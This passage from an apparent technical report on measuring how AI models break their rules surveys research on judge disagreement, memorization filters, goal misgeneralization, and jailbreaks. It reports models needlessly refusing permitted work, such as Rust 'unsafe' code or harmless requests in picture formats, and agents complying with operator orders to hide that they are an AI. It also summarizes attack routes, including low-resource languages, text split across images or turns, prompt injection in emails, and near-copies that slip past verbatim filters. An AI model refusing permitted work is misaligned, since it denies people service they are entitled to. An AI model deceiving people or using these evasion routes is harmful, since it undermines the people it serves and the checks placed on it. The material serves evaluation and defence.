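
Those agreement rates are less impressive than they sound, because judges who flagged replies at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

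kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The judges flagged about 40% of replies on average, so two judges would agree by chance about 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. They actually agreed 72% of the time on average, which is 42% of the way from chance to full agreement, so kappa is 0.42.

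Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text, and few to plain oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a list of other topics. The judge o3 found nothing false in the list and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories, in its judgment, sacrifices factual accuracy. The Model Spec calls for accuracy but does not specify whether a deliberate omission counts against it. Which judge was stricter varied by case. Claude 4 Sonnet passed a reply about how banks assess loans that o3 failed for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

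The failure rate on the same replies differs by nearly 13 percentage points between the strictest judge and the most lenient. This disagreement matters for the telescoping sum because it is larger than the whole specification term in the invented example.

Developers can use disagreement over whether replies obey a rule to find rules that need rewriting. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for Claude, and had five language models judge whether replies in real conversations obeyed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

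It takes only one dissenter among the five judges to break unanimity, though. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, they would disagree in half of all conversations. For them to disagree in 85%, each would have to depart from it about a third of the time. The rules with the most disagreement therefore do look unclear, but disagreement near 50% may only reflect judges' mistakes.

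He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by rewording five rules. They had one judge model read each rule in twelve ways, adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. A second model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that lowered the entropy. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The new wording is hardly more precise to a human reader, so the improvement may depend as much on this particular judge model as on the text.

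Rewording a rule can also change its meaning. One original rule required replies to discourage and oppose torture. The revised version only forbids promoting or condoning it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A neutral history of torture would satisfy the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial shift in meaning here, but a developer who wanted active opposition would now have a clearer rule and a larger specification error. As He and colleagues acknowledge, consistent judgements do not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent.

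When a developer trains a model on human labels, the labellers' own interpretations also become part of the written rule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examined two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two replies. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which reply each of 21 principles favoured. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the labeller had to decide which should take priority. In other pairs, every principle that favoured a reply favoured the same one, yet people chose the opposite reply in 28.9% of those pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

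*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, which seems too harsh on the labellers. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so Buyl and colleagues had to borrow one from another project, and GPT-4o may have misapplied it. The figures are better evidence of how much labelled examples depend on the labellers' own judgement, which a developer cannot later recover by reading a list of principles.

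### Making enforcement perfect

Specification error is easiest to see when enforcement is perfect. A tester can arrange this with an output check that replaces any reply that breaks the written rule with a fixed refusal. The system then never breaks the written rule, whatever the prompt. F(training, D^), F(natural, D^) and F(attacked, D^) are all zero, and the sum reduces to

F(attacked, D*) = specification error

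In the invented example, the filter would block the 30 replies that break the written rule and let through the 16 that break only the intended one. Specification error would be 16 points instead of 11, because the 5 wrongly banned replies would no longer offset the wrongly permitted ones. Those 5 would instead be lost answers, out of the 59 replies the developer would have accepted. A tester who uses this method therefore has to report lost answers alongside the failure rate.

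Kim and colleagues applied this kind of filter to DecodingTrust, a benchmark that includes a test for toxic language. The benchmark counts a reply as toxic if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rates it above 0.5. They used the same scorer as an output filter and replaced every reply above the threshold with a short apology. Measured toxicity fell to zero for all five models they tested. To check whether the filter hurt performance on another task, they also ran it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages of text, and every model's score stayed the same.

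The zero was guaranteed because the same program blocked the replies and graded them. Kim and colleagues argue that such a benchmark tests only enforcement. A developer could get a perfect score without learning whether Perspective API's definition of toxicity is right. Kim and colleagues cite work on the API's failures, including a tendency to rate German text as more toxic. To find out what the filter wrongly permits, people would have to read the replies that passed and judge them by the intended rule.

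The unchanged SQuAD scores do show that the filter did not spoil harmless answers of this one type. When Kim and colleagues instead used the classifier from HarmBench, another benchmark for attacks, as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to SQuAD questions and cut the score from 51.7 to 16.8. A system with this filter would be perfectly safe by HarmBench's definition, even though it would be nearly useless for answering questions.

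Those rejections count as specification error if the tester treats the classifier itself as the written rule, because that rule bans far too much. If the written rule is instead the standard that GPT-4 applied, the rule may be sound and the classifier may have failed to generalize. HarmBench trained the classifier to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on attacks, and answers about short reading passages look nothing like that material. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a tester has to choose one before measuring and keep to it.

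Other wrongly blocked requests raise the same question. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, which they attribute to its safety classifier. They also found a refusal to write code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a standard part of the programming language that has nothing to do with hacking. When Xie and colleagues tried to audit the Model Spec with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's restrictions on hacking-related content blocked most of their requests, although they were only checking a public document for contradictions. Anthropic's written policy may well allow all of this, but an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the policy or the classifier is at fault.

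The method is also limited because a filter needs a written rule that a program can apply, such as a word search or a score with a threshold. Applying a prose document like the Model Spec requires a judge, so the filter enforces that judge's reading. With a kappa of 0.42 between judges, a system that never broke the Model Spec according to o3 would still break it quite often according to Claude 4 Sonnet.

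### A crisp rule that misses its purpose

A filter that enforces "never output the word purple" leaves no failures, because the written rule is the whole intention. When a precise rule serves a further purpose, such as protecting privacy, enforcing it can still leave failures. Language models memorize parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them, which can expose personal information or infringe copyright. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) studied an obvious remedy: forbidding any output that repeats a long enough stretch of the training text word for word.

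Ippolito and colleagues built a program that enforces such a rule without exception. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model adds a token, the program checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list. If so, the program removes that token from the options and the model picks another. The list held every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the training data, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. The researchers stored the list in a compact form that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one.

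The filter made the models' output less similar to the training text, but some near-copies remained. When the program blocks the most likely token, the next most likely is often a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or different whitespace. The model can then go on copying until the next block. The program finds no violation in the result, although a person would see it as the same text. In 0.16% of cases, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered output had been.

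Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in a commercial product. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over roughly 150 characters. When they gave it passages of widely duplicated text, it sometimes continued them with small changes in capitals, spelling or spacing that got past the block. Prompts in a slightly different style, of the kind an ordinary programmer might write, also led it to reproduce memorized code in that style. Judged by the written rule, the filter in the first experiment did not fail on any prompt, so every near-copy it let through was specification error.

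Ippolito and colleagues counted a passage as an approximate copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For models without a filter, this definition found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did, so in the worst case a rule against exact copies would miss about half of the copying. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at examples, and warn that it probably includes some passages that a person would not call copies and misses others that a person would.

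Later work supports this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found substantially more memorization when near-copies were counted as well as exact ones. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) found that Ippolito and colleagues' filter made text only marginally less similar to its source. Having a model rewrite the passages that contained long quotations worked better, perhaps because rewriting changes the whole passage rather than a few tokens.

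*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The output was a 99.2% match, and most of the differences were formatting or American spellings in place of British ones. A rule against exact copies of whole books would permit this output, while a rule against copying ten tokens in a row would flag almost all of it. But a filter that enforced the second rule one token at a time might only add more small differences.

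Changing the length of the banned sequence does not solve the problem. A shorter limit bans common phrases that nobody would call copied, while a longer one permits more real copying. At any length, the rule treats a quotation from a president's speech the same as someone's home address, although only the address threatens privacy. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which already handles paraphrase and reordered words. They expect no single definition to suffice, because what counts as copying differs between English prose and computer code, and each new definition leads to new variations that it does not cover.

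## Generalization error: when training does not carry the rule to ordinary new prompts

A model that learned a rule from examples may obey it on every training prompt and break it on a new customer's question, even when the rule and the labels are right and the customer means no harm. The model contains no check that it applies to every reply, unlike a program that searches replies for a banned sequence of words.

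### Many rules fit the same examples

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, and told Gopher to give the answer once it had all the values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask a question like "What's 6?" before evaluating it.

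The examples and the instruction were both correct, but the examples fit two rules: "ask for whatever you don't know, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". These rules differ only when the model already knows everything it needs, and no example covered that case. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

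They distinguish three objectives: the one designers intend, the one designers build into training, and the one that best describes what the model does. A gap between what designers intend and what they build corresponds to specification error. A gap between what they build and what the model does covers both generalization error and robustness error.

The broader problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The process has no basis for choosing among these models, so it returns an arbitrary one, and they may behave very differently on other kinds of data. The usual test, on examples held back at random from the training set, will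 not reveal the difference.

Sometimes the wrong pattern helps a model fit its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink would help any model trained on those photographs predict the label. By contrast, when training is underspecified, the pattern a model learns depends partly on chance, so two models that differ only in their random seed (which sets, for example, the starting weights and the order of the data) can fail on different inputs. A developer can therefore retrain with a new seed and see whether the same prompts fail.

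*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on 150 small language models, with a fixed set of 3,212 disguised harmful requests. Models that shared a pretraining run had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. Repeating the pretraining on the same data with a new seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, even though the safety training was the same. These prompts are attacks, so the study does not measure failures on ordinary prompts, but it shows that the training data did not fully determine which prompts the models would fail on.

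Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately exploited underspecification. They trained models on documents about a specification before the final fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents. In a toy version, the fine-tuning data only expressed preferences among cheeses. One model was trained on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, the other on documents that explained them by favouring America. Each model then applied the value from its documents to subjects other than cheese.

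With real training data, it can be hard to tell underspecification from a bad rule. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned mostly from harmless questions. On those questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" produce the same answers, so the advice would be a generalization error. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers. The written rule would then be at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

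### Abilities that safety training does not cover

Underspecification matters more because safety examples do not cover everything a model can do. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained in *Jailbroken* that developers pretrain a model on a much larger and more varied body of text than they use for safety training, so it picks up abilities that no safety example exercises. When a prompt calls on one of these abilities, the model can follow the instruction but may not apply the rule. They called this mismatched generalization and used it to explain attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They also argued that making models larger could widen the gap unless developers extended safety training to match.

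Those models are long out of date, but the explanation also covers ordinary users, such as the bank customer who writes in Portuguese.

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) changed the form of harmful requests while keeping their meaning fixed. Their standard for structural safety generalization is that a safe reply to one version of a request should guarantee a safe reply to every equivalent version. They used language models to write 500 requests, then presented them as text, as a picture of the text, or as several pictures that each held part of it. With a separate set of 4,136 requests, they compared a single message with the same text spread over several turns. They did not optimize the wording against any model.

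Spreading the text over several turns raised the average success rate only from 21.0% to 24.1%, while using several pictures instead of one raised it from 16.4% to 28.4%. Both comparisons include versions that hide words behind a code, which are close to attacks. The plainest versions are better evidence about ordinary use, since people often write in their own language or send a screenshot. The figures below show the percentage of requests that produced a harmful reply.

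| Model | English text | Welsh text | Tamil text | English text in one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 18 | 28 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The form of prompt that caused the most failures varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed less often than GPT-4o on English text but failed on most of the pictures, while GPT-4o mini did worse in Tamil and slightly better with pictures. The Welsh and Tamil rates have standard errors of up to 6 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The threshold for failure was also low, since any score above zero from the automated judge counted.

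The zeros are weak evidence of safety because the models properly understood only about 45% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in text, and under 3% of those in pictures. A model that cannot understand a request cannot give a harmful answer to it, so the failure rate may rise as the model's Welsh improves.

Similar averages can also hide different failures. Of the successful requests to Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. A developer who fixed every failure found with single messages would have missed the larger group.

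Broomfield and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, and the system refused if GPT-4o refused the rewritten version. On the disguised picture prompts that had worked best against GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o had evidently learned to refuse most of these requests but failed to do so when they arrived in an unfamiliar form, so rewriting the definition of a harmful request would not have helped.

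Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the same study, Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual picture formats, perhaps because such formats had appeared in its training mainly in examples of misuse.

### Rules that a business adds in the prompt

Many businesses never train a model themselves, but put their rules in the system message and rely on the model's general training to make it obey them. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee et al., 2026) tested this approach with eight invented organizations, including a carmaker, a bank and a healthcare provider. Each had a list of things its chatbot may do and a list of things it must not do. The healthcare chatbot could give clinic locations but could not diagnose anyone. Language models wrote the test requests and checked that each matched its intended policy. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human reviewers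 about 95% of the time.

| Type of request | Number | Handled correctly, range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted, plain | 384 | 97.5–99.8% |
| Permitted, but resembling a banned request | 2,177 | 80–97% |
| Banned, plain | 516 | 13–40% |
| Banned, disguised | 2,843 | 3–20% |

The paper's abstract gives the 13–40% range for adversarial requests, but the results give it for plain banned requests. This makes the finding more serious, because a customer might ask these questions without trying to get round a rule. The plain banned requests and both types of permitted request therefore belong under generalization error. The disguised requests come close to attacks, since Choi and colleagues produced them with six techniques for concealing intent, such as hypothetical scenarios, but they did not search for the wording that worked best against each model.

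Nobody trained these models on the organizations' rules, so only the failure rate on natural prompts is available. That rate was 60–87% for the plain banned requests, but it probably overstates how often the chatbots broke a rule, because a reply to a banned request passed only if it explicitly refused. If a customer asks the carmaker's chatbot how a car compares with a rival's, and the chatbot describes only its own company's car, the reply obeys the ban on mentioning competitors but fails the test.

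Choi and colleagues read the failed replies to disguised requests and found that most appeared to be real violations. With GPT-5, 33% of these replies simply complied, and 62% began with a refusal but then supplied the banned content. The researchers did not report the same breakdown for plain requests.

As one attempted remedy, they placed a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, in front of each of five chatbots, gave it the same policies, and had it decide only whether to allow or block each request. The combined systems handled about 97% of the plain banned requests correctly and still answered 93–95% of the plain permitted ones. The policies must have been clear enough to apply to plain requests, so the chatbots' failures cannot be mainly specification error. However, the filter blocked too many permitted requests that resembled banned ones, and correct handling of these fell to 35–38%.

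Training also helped. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on seven of the organizations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company. Its correct refusals of disguised requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted requests. Obeying a policy in the prompt seems to be partly a general skill that a model can learn from some organizations and apply to another. Model size mattered less. In the Gemma 3 family, correct refusals of plain banned requests rose from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 27 billion.

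Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a comparable test in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, with 103 rules for five kinds of application. They rewrote the unsafe prompts to simulate users who hide their intent, so the test's scores mix generalization error with robustness error.

### Audits against the makers' own documents

A developer's own specification is a fairer standard than a fictional company's policy, since the developer has had the chance to train for it. But GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* describes significant gaps in the existing evidence that models follow their specifications.

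OpenAI's audit is the closest to ordinary use. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested 225 clauses of the Model Spec with 596 short conversations and deliberately left out trick prompts. In one conversation, a developer has instructed a bot to answer with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user politely asks for three. A grading model, given the Model Spec and a short note on the relevant clause, scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

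GPT-4o failed on 28% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking on 11% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 13%. With 596 conversations, the two lower rates each have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the later model may be no worse. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which could have favoured its own replies. Part of GPT-4o's higher rate reflects changes to the Model Spec after its training, and that part is not generalization error. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or frequency. Many clauses also concern style or quality, so the failure rates do not measure how often replies are dangerous.

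*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies by giving each one prompts about its own company's published rules. A model from the same company judged the answers. By that test, Anthropic's model failed 18% of the time, OpenAI's 24% and Google's 36%.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary failure rates. An automated loop wrote the prompts, using scores of GPT-4.1's replies to guide further prompts, and the researchers then selected prompts from across the whole range of scores. This ensured that many prompts were difficult, and may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage because the loop used its model. The Google rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, and Google may never have trained Gemini on them. Some failures also came from faults in the rules themselves. For example, judges marked models down for explaining CPR in an emergency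 because the Model Spec called for generic advice.

Violation rates have varied most between models in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) tested 16 models in simulated businesses where the operator's instructions led to something the model's maker prohibits. In one scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The share of runs with a violation ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and was more than half for nine of the models.

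Nobody searched for adversarial inputs here, but the operator did ask for the banned act, so the rates do not describe typical office work. The rates also come from raw verdicts by judge models on sometimes ambiguous policies. Most of these policies tell customers what they may not do with the service, and only OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that commit the model itself to certain behaviour. For the other companies, a high rate may mean that nobody tried to train the model to follow the policy, rather than that training failed to generalize.

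### Measuring the term

None of these audits isolates generalization error, because the failures they report on new prompts include any training residual. Subtracting that residual requires testing the model on its training prompts with the same rule and the same judge, and usually only the developer has those prompts.

The new prompts should differ from the training prompts in known ways. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test suited to this. A stratified test breaks down one set of results by a feature such as topic. A shifted test uses new prompts that differ from the training data in a specified way, such as covering a subject the developer left out. A contrastive test compares matched versions of the same input, as Broomfield and colleagues did with pictures and languages.

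New prompts may be harder than old ones, but comparing matched versions of the same request largely solves this problem. If a model refuses a request in English and grants it in Tamil, the request itself has not become harder to judge. Topics can't be matched this closely, because a question about pensions has no exact equivalent about shares. To test generalization across topics, the developer can keep the test prompts fixed and vary the training instead.

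Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains its chatbot only on questions about shares. The chatbot fails on 1% of those training prompts and 12% of new questions about pensions, so generalization error is 11 percentage points. A second version, trained with pension examples added, fails on 3% of the same pension questions. Missing coverage accounts for 9 of the 11 points. The other 2 may come from pension questions being harder, and adding more of them to the training data might not help. A new random seed can also change which prompts fail, so the bank should train each version more than once before trusting the difference.

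Three practical matters can distort the result:

- **Overlap.** To limit leakage from training to test data, Chang and colleagues removed prompts that shared runs of eight tokens with the safety data. A check like this will miss paraphrases.
- **The judge's accuracy.** Using the same judge throughout is not enough if it is worse at some languages. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable English replies and 10% of acceptable Welsh ones would report 8 points of generalization error in a model that never broke the rule. People need to check a sample of verdicts in each language.
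- **The number of prompts.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, by the usual statistical standard, a tester needs about 1,100 prompts of each kind. COMPASS has between 50 and 80 plain banned requests for each organization, enough to detect its very large failures but not a small difference between two industries.

Testers can also check only the differences they think of in advance, such as topic, language and format. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) concerns risk that emerges gradually over a conversation, which a test of single messages would miss. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI noticed this behavior only because it was monitoring a limited release,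 and then wrote new tests based on what it had seen.

Training on general principles might reduce the need to foresee every case. Li and colleagues report that training on their documents substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a related method, training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, made no substantial difference in more realistic chat and agent tests.

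A tester should choose the languages, topics and formats before seeing any results and report the results for all of them, because picking the worst one afterwards is a kind of search.

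## Robustness error: when someone searches for inputs that break the rule

A tester who tries twenty languages and reports only the worst result is reporting a maximum instead of an average. An attacker deliberately looks for the worst result too, among far more than twenty candidates. A failure on one ordinary prompt in ten thousand barely changes the averages used to measure generalization error, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time.

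### Natural error and boundary error

Image classifiers have an exact formula for the step from the average case to the worst case. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, considered a classifier that sorts pictures into two classes, and an attacker who can alter each picture by at most a small distance ε. They defined three rates:

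- *Natural error* is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier labels wrongly.
- *Boundary error* is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the label flips.
- *Robust error* is the share of pictures that have a wrongly labelled version within ε, counting the original itself.

These satisfy

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The sum is exact because every picture that counts towards robust error is either already misclassified or classified correctly but with a misclassified neighbour. Robust error can't be lower than natural error, since the attacker can always leave the picture alone.

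The robustness term in the telescoping sum can be negative. It was minus 0.7 points for one of the "purple" models because the attack inputs worked less well than plain questions. A tester can prevent negative values by using the same goals for both rates and counting a goal as achieved if either the plain request or the attack succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which minimizing natural error maximizes robust error. The data lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of zero, but each point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive, much like a chatbot that refuses every request, has no decision boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

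In this example, the definition counts the accurate classifier's correct answer as a mistake when the attacker moves a point into the next stripe, because the true label changes too. Robust error is a sensible measure only if ε is small enough that the true label stays the same.

With pictures, ε can be a change too small to see, but text has no agreed equivalent. Changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, while translating the whole prompt leaves the request the same. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks on language models may therefore change the prompt without limit. But if every prompt counts as a neighbour of every other, a single prompt that breaks the rule makes robust error 100%, and boundary error no longer measures closeness.

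A tester can instead treat all prompts that seek the same forbidden output as neighbours. The right answer is then the same for every prompt, but nobody can check a set that large. Even for image classifiers, finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in most practical settings. Measured robustness error tends to be too low because the attacker may have missed the worst prompts. Mathematical proofs can put an upper bound on the error, but Schwinn and colleagues consider them very hard to extend to models this large.

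Another difference from the classifiers is that language models generate words partly at random. The same prompt can cause a failure on one try and not the next, so it has a probability of causing failure instead of a fixed label.

### How repetition turns rare failures into likely ones

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, shows that repeated attempts can break a rule even when *p*, the chance per attempt, is very small. A model with *p* = 0.001 will look safe in a test that draws one reply per prompt, but an attacker has about a 10% chance of success in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. For any small *p*, it takes about 1/*p* attempts to reach 63%. If training makes a failure ten times rarer, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which may take little effort if a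 program sends the prompts.

To measure the effect of repetition alone, Nguyen and colleagues sent a model 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times each at the default randomness setting. Reading the replies by hand, they found that about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once. If every request had the same chance of success, half a percent per attempt would produce this result. The researchers suggest that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression", making forbidden replies unlikely without ruling them out.

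The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated replies to the same prompt come close to meeting this assumption, because the model samples each reply separately. An attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets blocked after ten tries will succeed less often.

Goals also differ in difficulty, so the formula can be badly wrong when applied to an average rate. Suppose one goal has a 10% chance per attempt and another has 0.01%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly achieved the first and has a 1% chance of having achieved the second. The average success rate is about 50%, but applying the formula to the average chance of 5% gives 99%.

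Tests of AI agents show the same gap. In these tests, the attacker uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five prompt injection tasks tried on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two news reports, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's account of the safety document for Opus 4.6, give similar figures for later Claude models. The VentureBeat report covers tests of an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

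| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using the screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Using 159 harmful requests and models from several companies, they found that each request followed the formula individually. The average over requests rose much more slowly because a small share of requests had tiny chances of success. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation, since every request succeeded against it within the budget and none remained to slow the average.

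Rare failures also add up when nobody is attacking. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models in use answer billions a day. At one failure per million queries, a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures. If query *i* has its own failure chance *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure among *n* queries is

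1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

They estimated these chances on a small test set and extrapolated how the largest chance would grow with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the largest chance among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary use but not for an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

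### How close the nearest failure is

Repeated attempts are a crude way to find a failure, because they ignore where the failures are. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates how close the nearest failure must be to a picture that a classifier labels correctly. It treats the picture's *n* colour values as the coordinates of a point and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to each value. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and that 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side of it.

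Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part has standard deviation *s*, however many values the picture has. A Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33*s* away. In general,

distance to the nearest error = −*s* × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1%.

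The noise moves an input a total distance of about *s*√*n*, because small changes in all *n* directions add up. Nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary rather than towards it. For images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, *n* = 3,072. With *s* = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary therefore has to cover less than a twentieth of the distance that the noise does.

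Making errors rarer moves the boundary surprisingly little. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the nearest error is still only 4.8*s* away. At that rate, an attacker who adds random noise would need about a million attempts for a 63% chance of success, but one who can work out the right direction, for example from access to the model's internals, may need very few.

Ford and colleagues found that the flat-boundary formula was roughly right for several real networks, even though their boundaries are curved. In one case, a network gave a particular wrong label to 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph. The formula estimated that the nearest error with that label was 0.246 away from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula doesn't guarantee a minimum distance.

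They also apply a theorem that holds whatever the shape of the set of errors. If the error rate in noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*s* × Φ⁻¹(error rate) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible distance. The theorem covers only pictures that already contain noise, so it does not limit how far a clean picture may be from an error.

### Are generalization and robustness different errors?

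Ford and colleagues treat random failures and attacks as coming from the same set of errors. Noise tests measure how often random changes to an input land in that set, and attacks measure how close the set is to the original input. Their training experiments mostly support this view. Training on noisy images made classifiers moderately harder to attack, and training on attacked images made them better at handling noise. Several published defences that other researchers had broken had not improved performance on noisy images either.

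Training a classifier against attacks does not always make it better at handling other altered inputs, even if both expose the same set of errors. One classifier of handwritten digits trained this way resisted small alterations but handled noise no better than before. Another scored only 55% on pictures with severely altered contrast, while the ordinary version scored 85%.

The result also links attacks to a classifier's errors on noisy pictures, so someone who knows only how it does on clean photographs can't use the formula. Similarly, a model's failure rate on natural prompts may be a poor guide to how it handles prompts that no ordinary user would write. It isn't clear what kind of random variation in text would correspond to noise in pictures.

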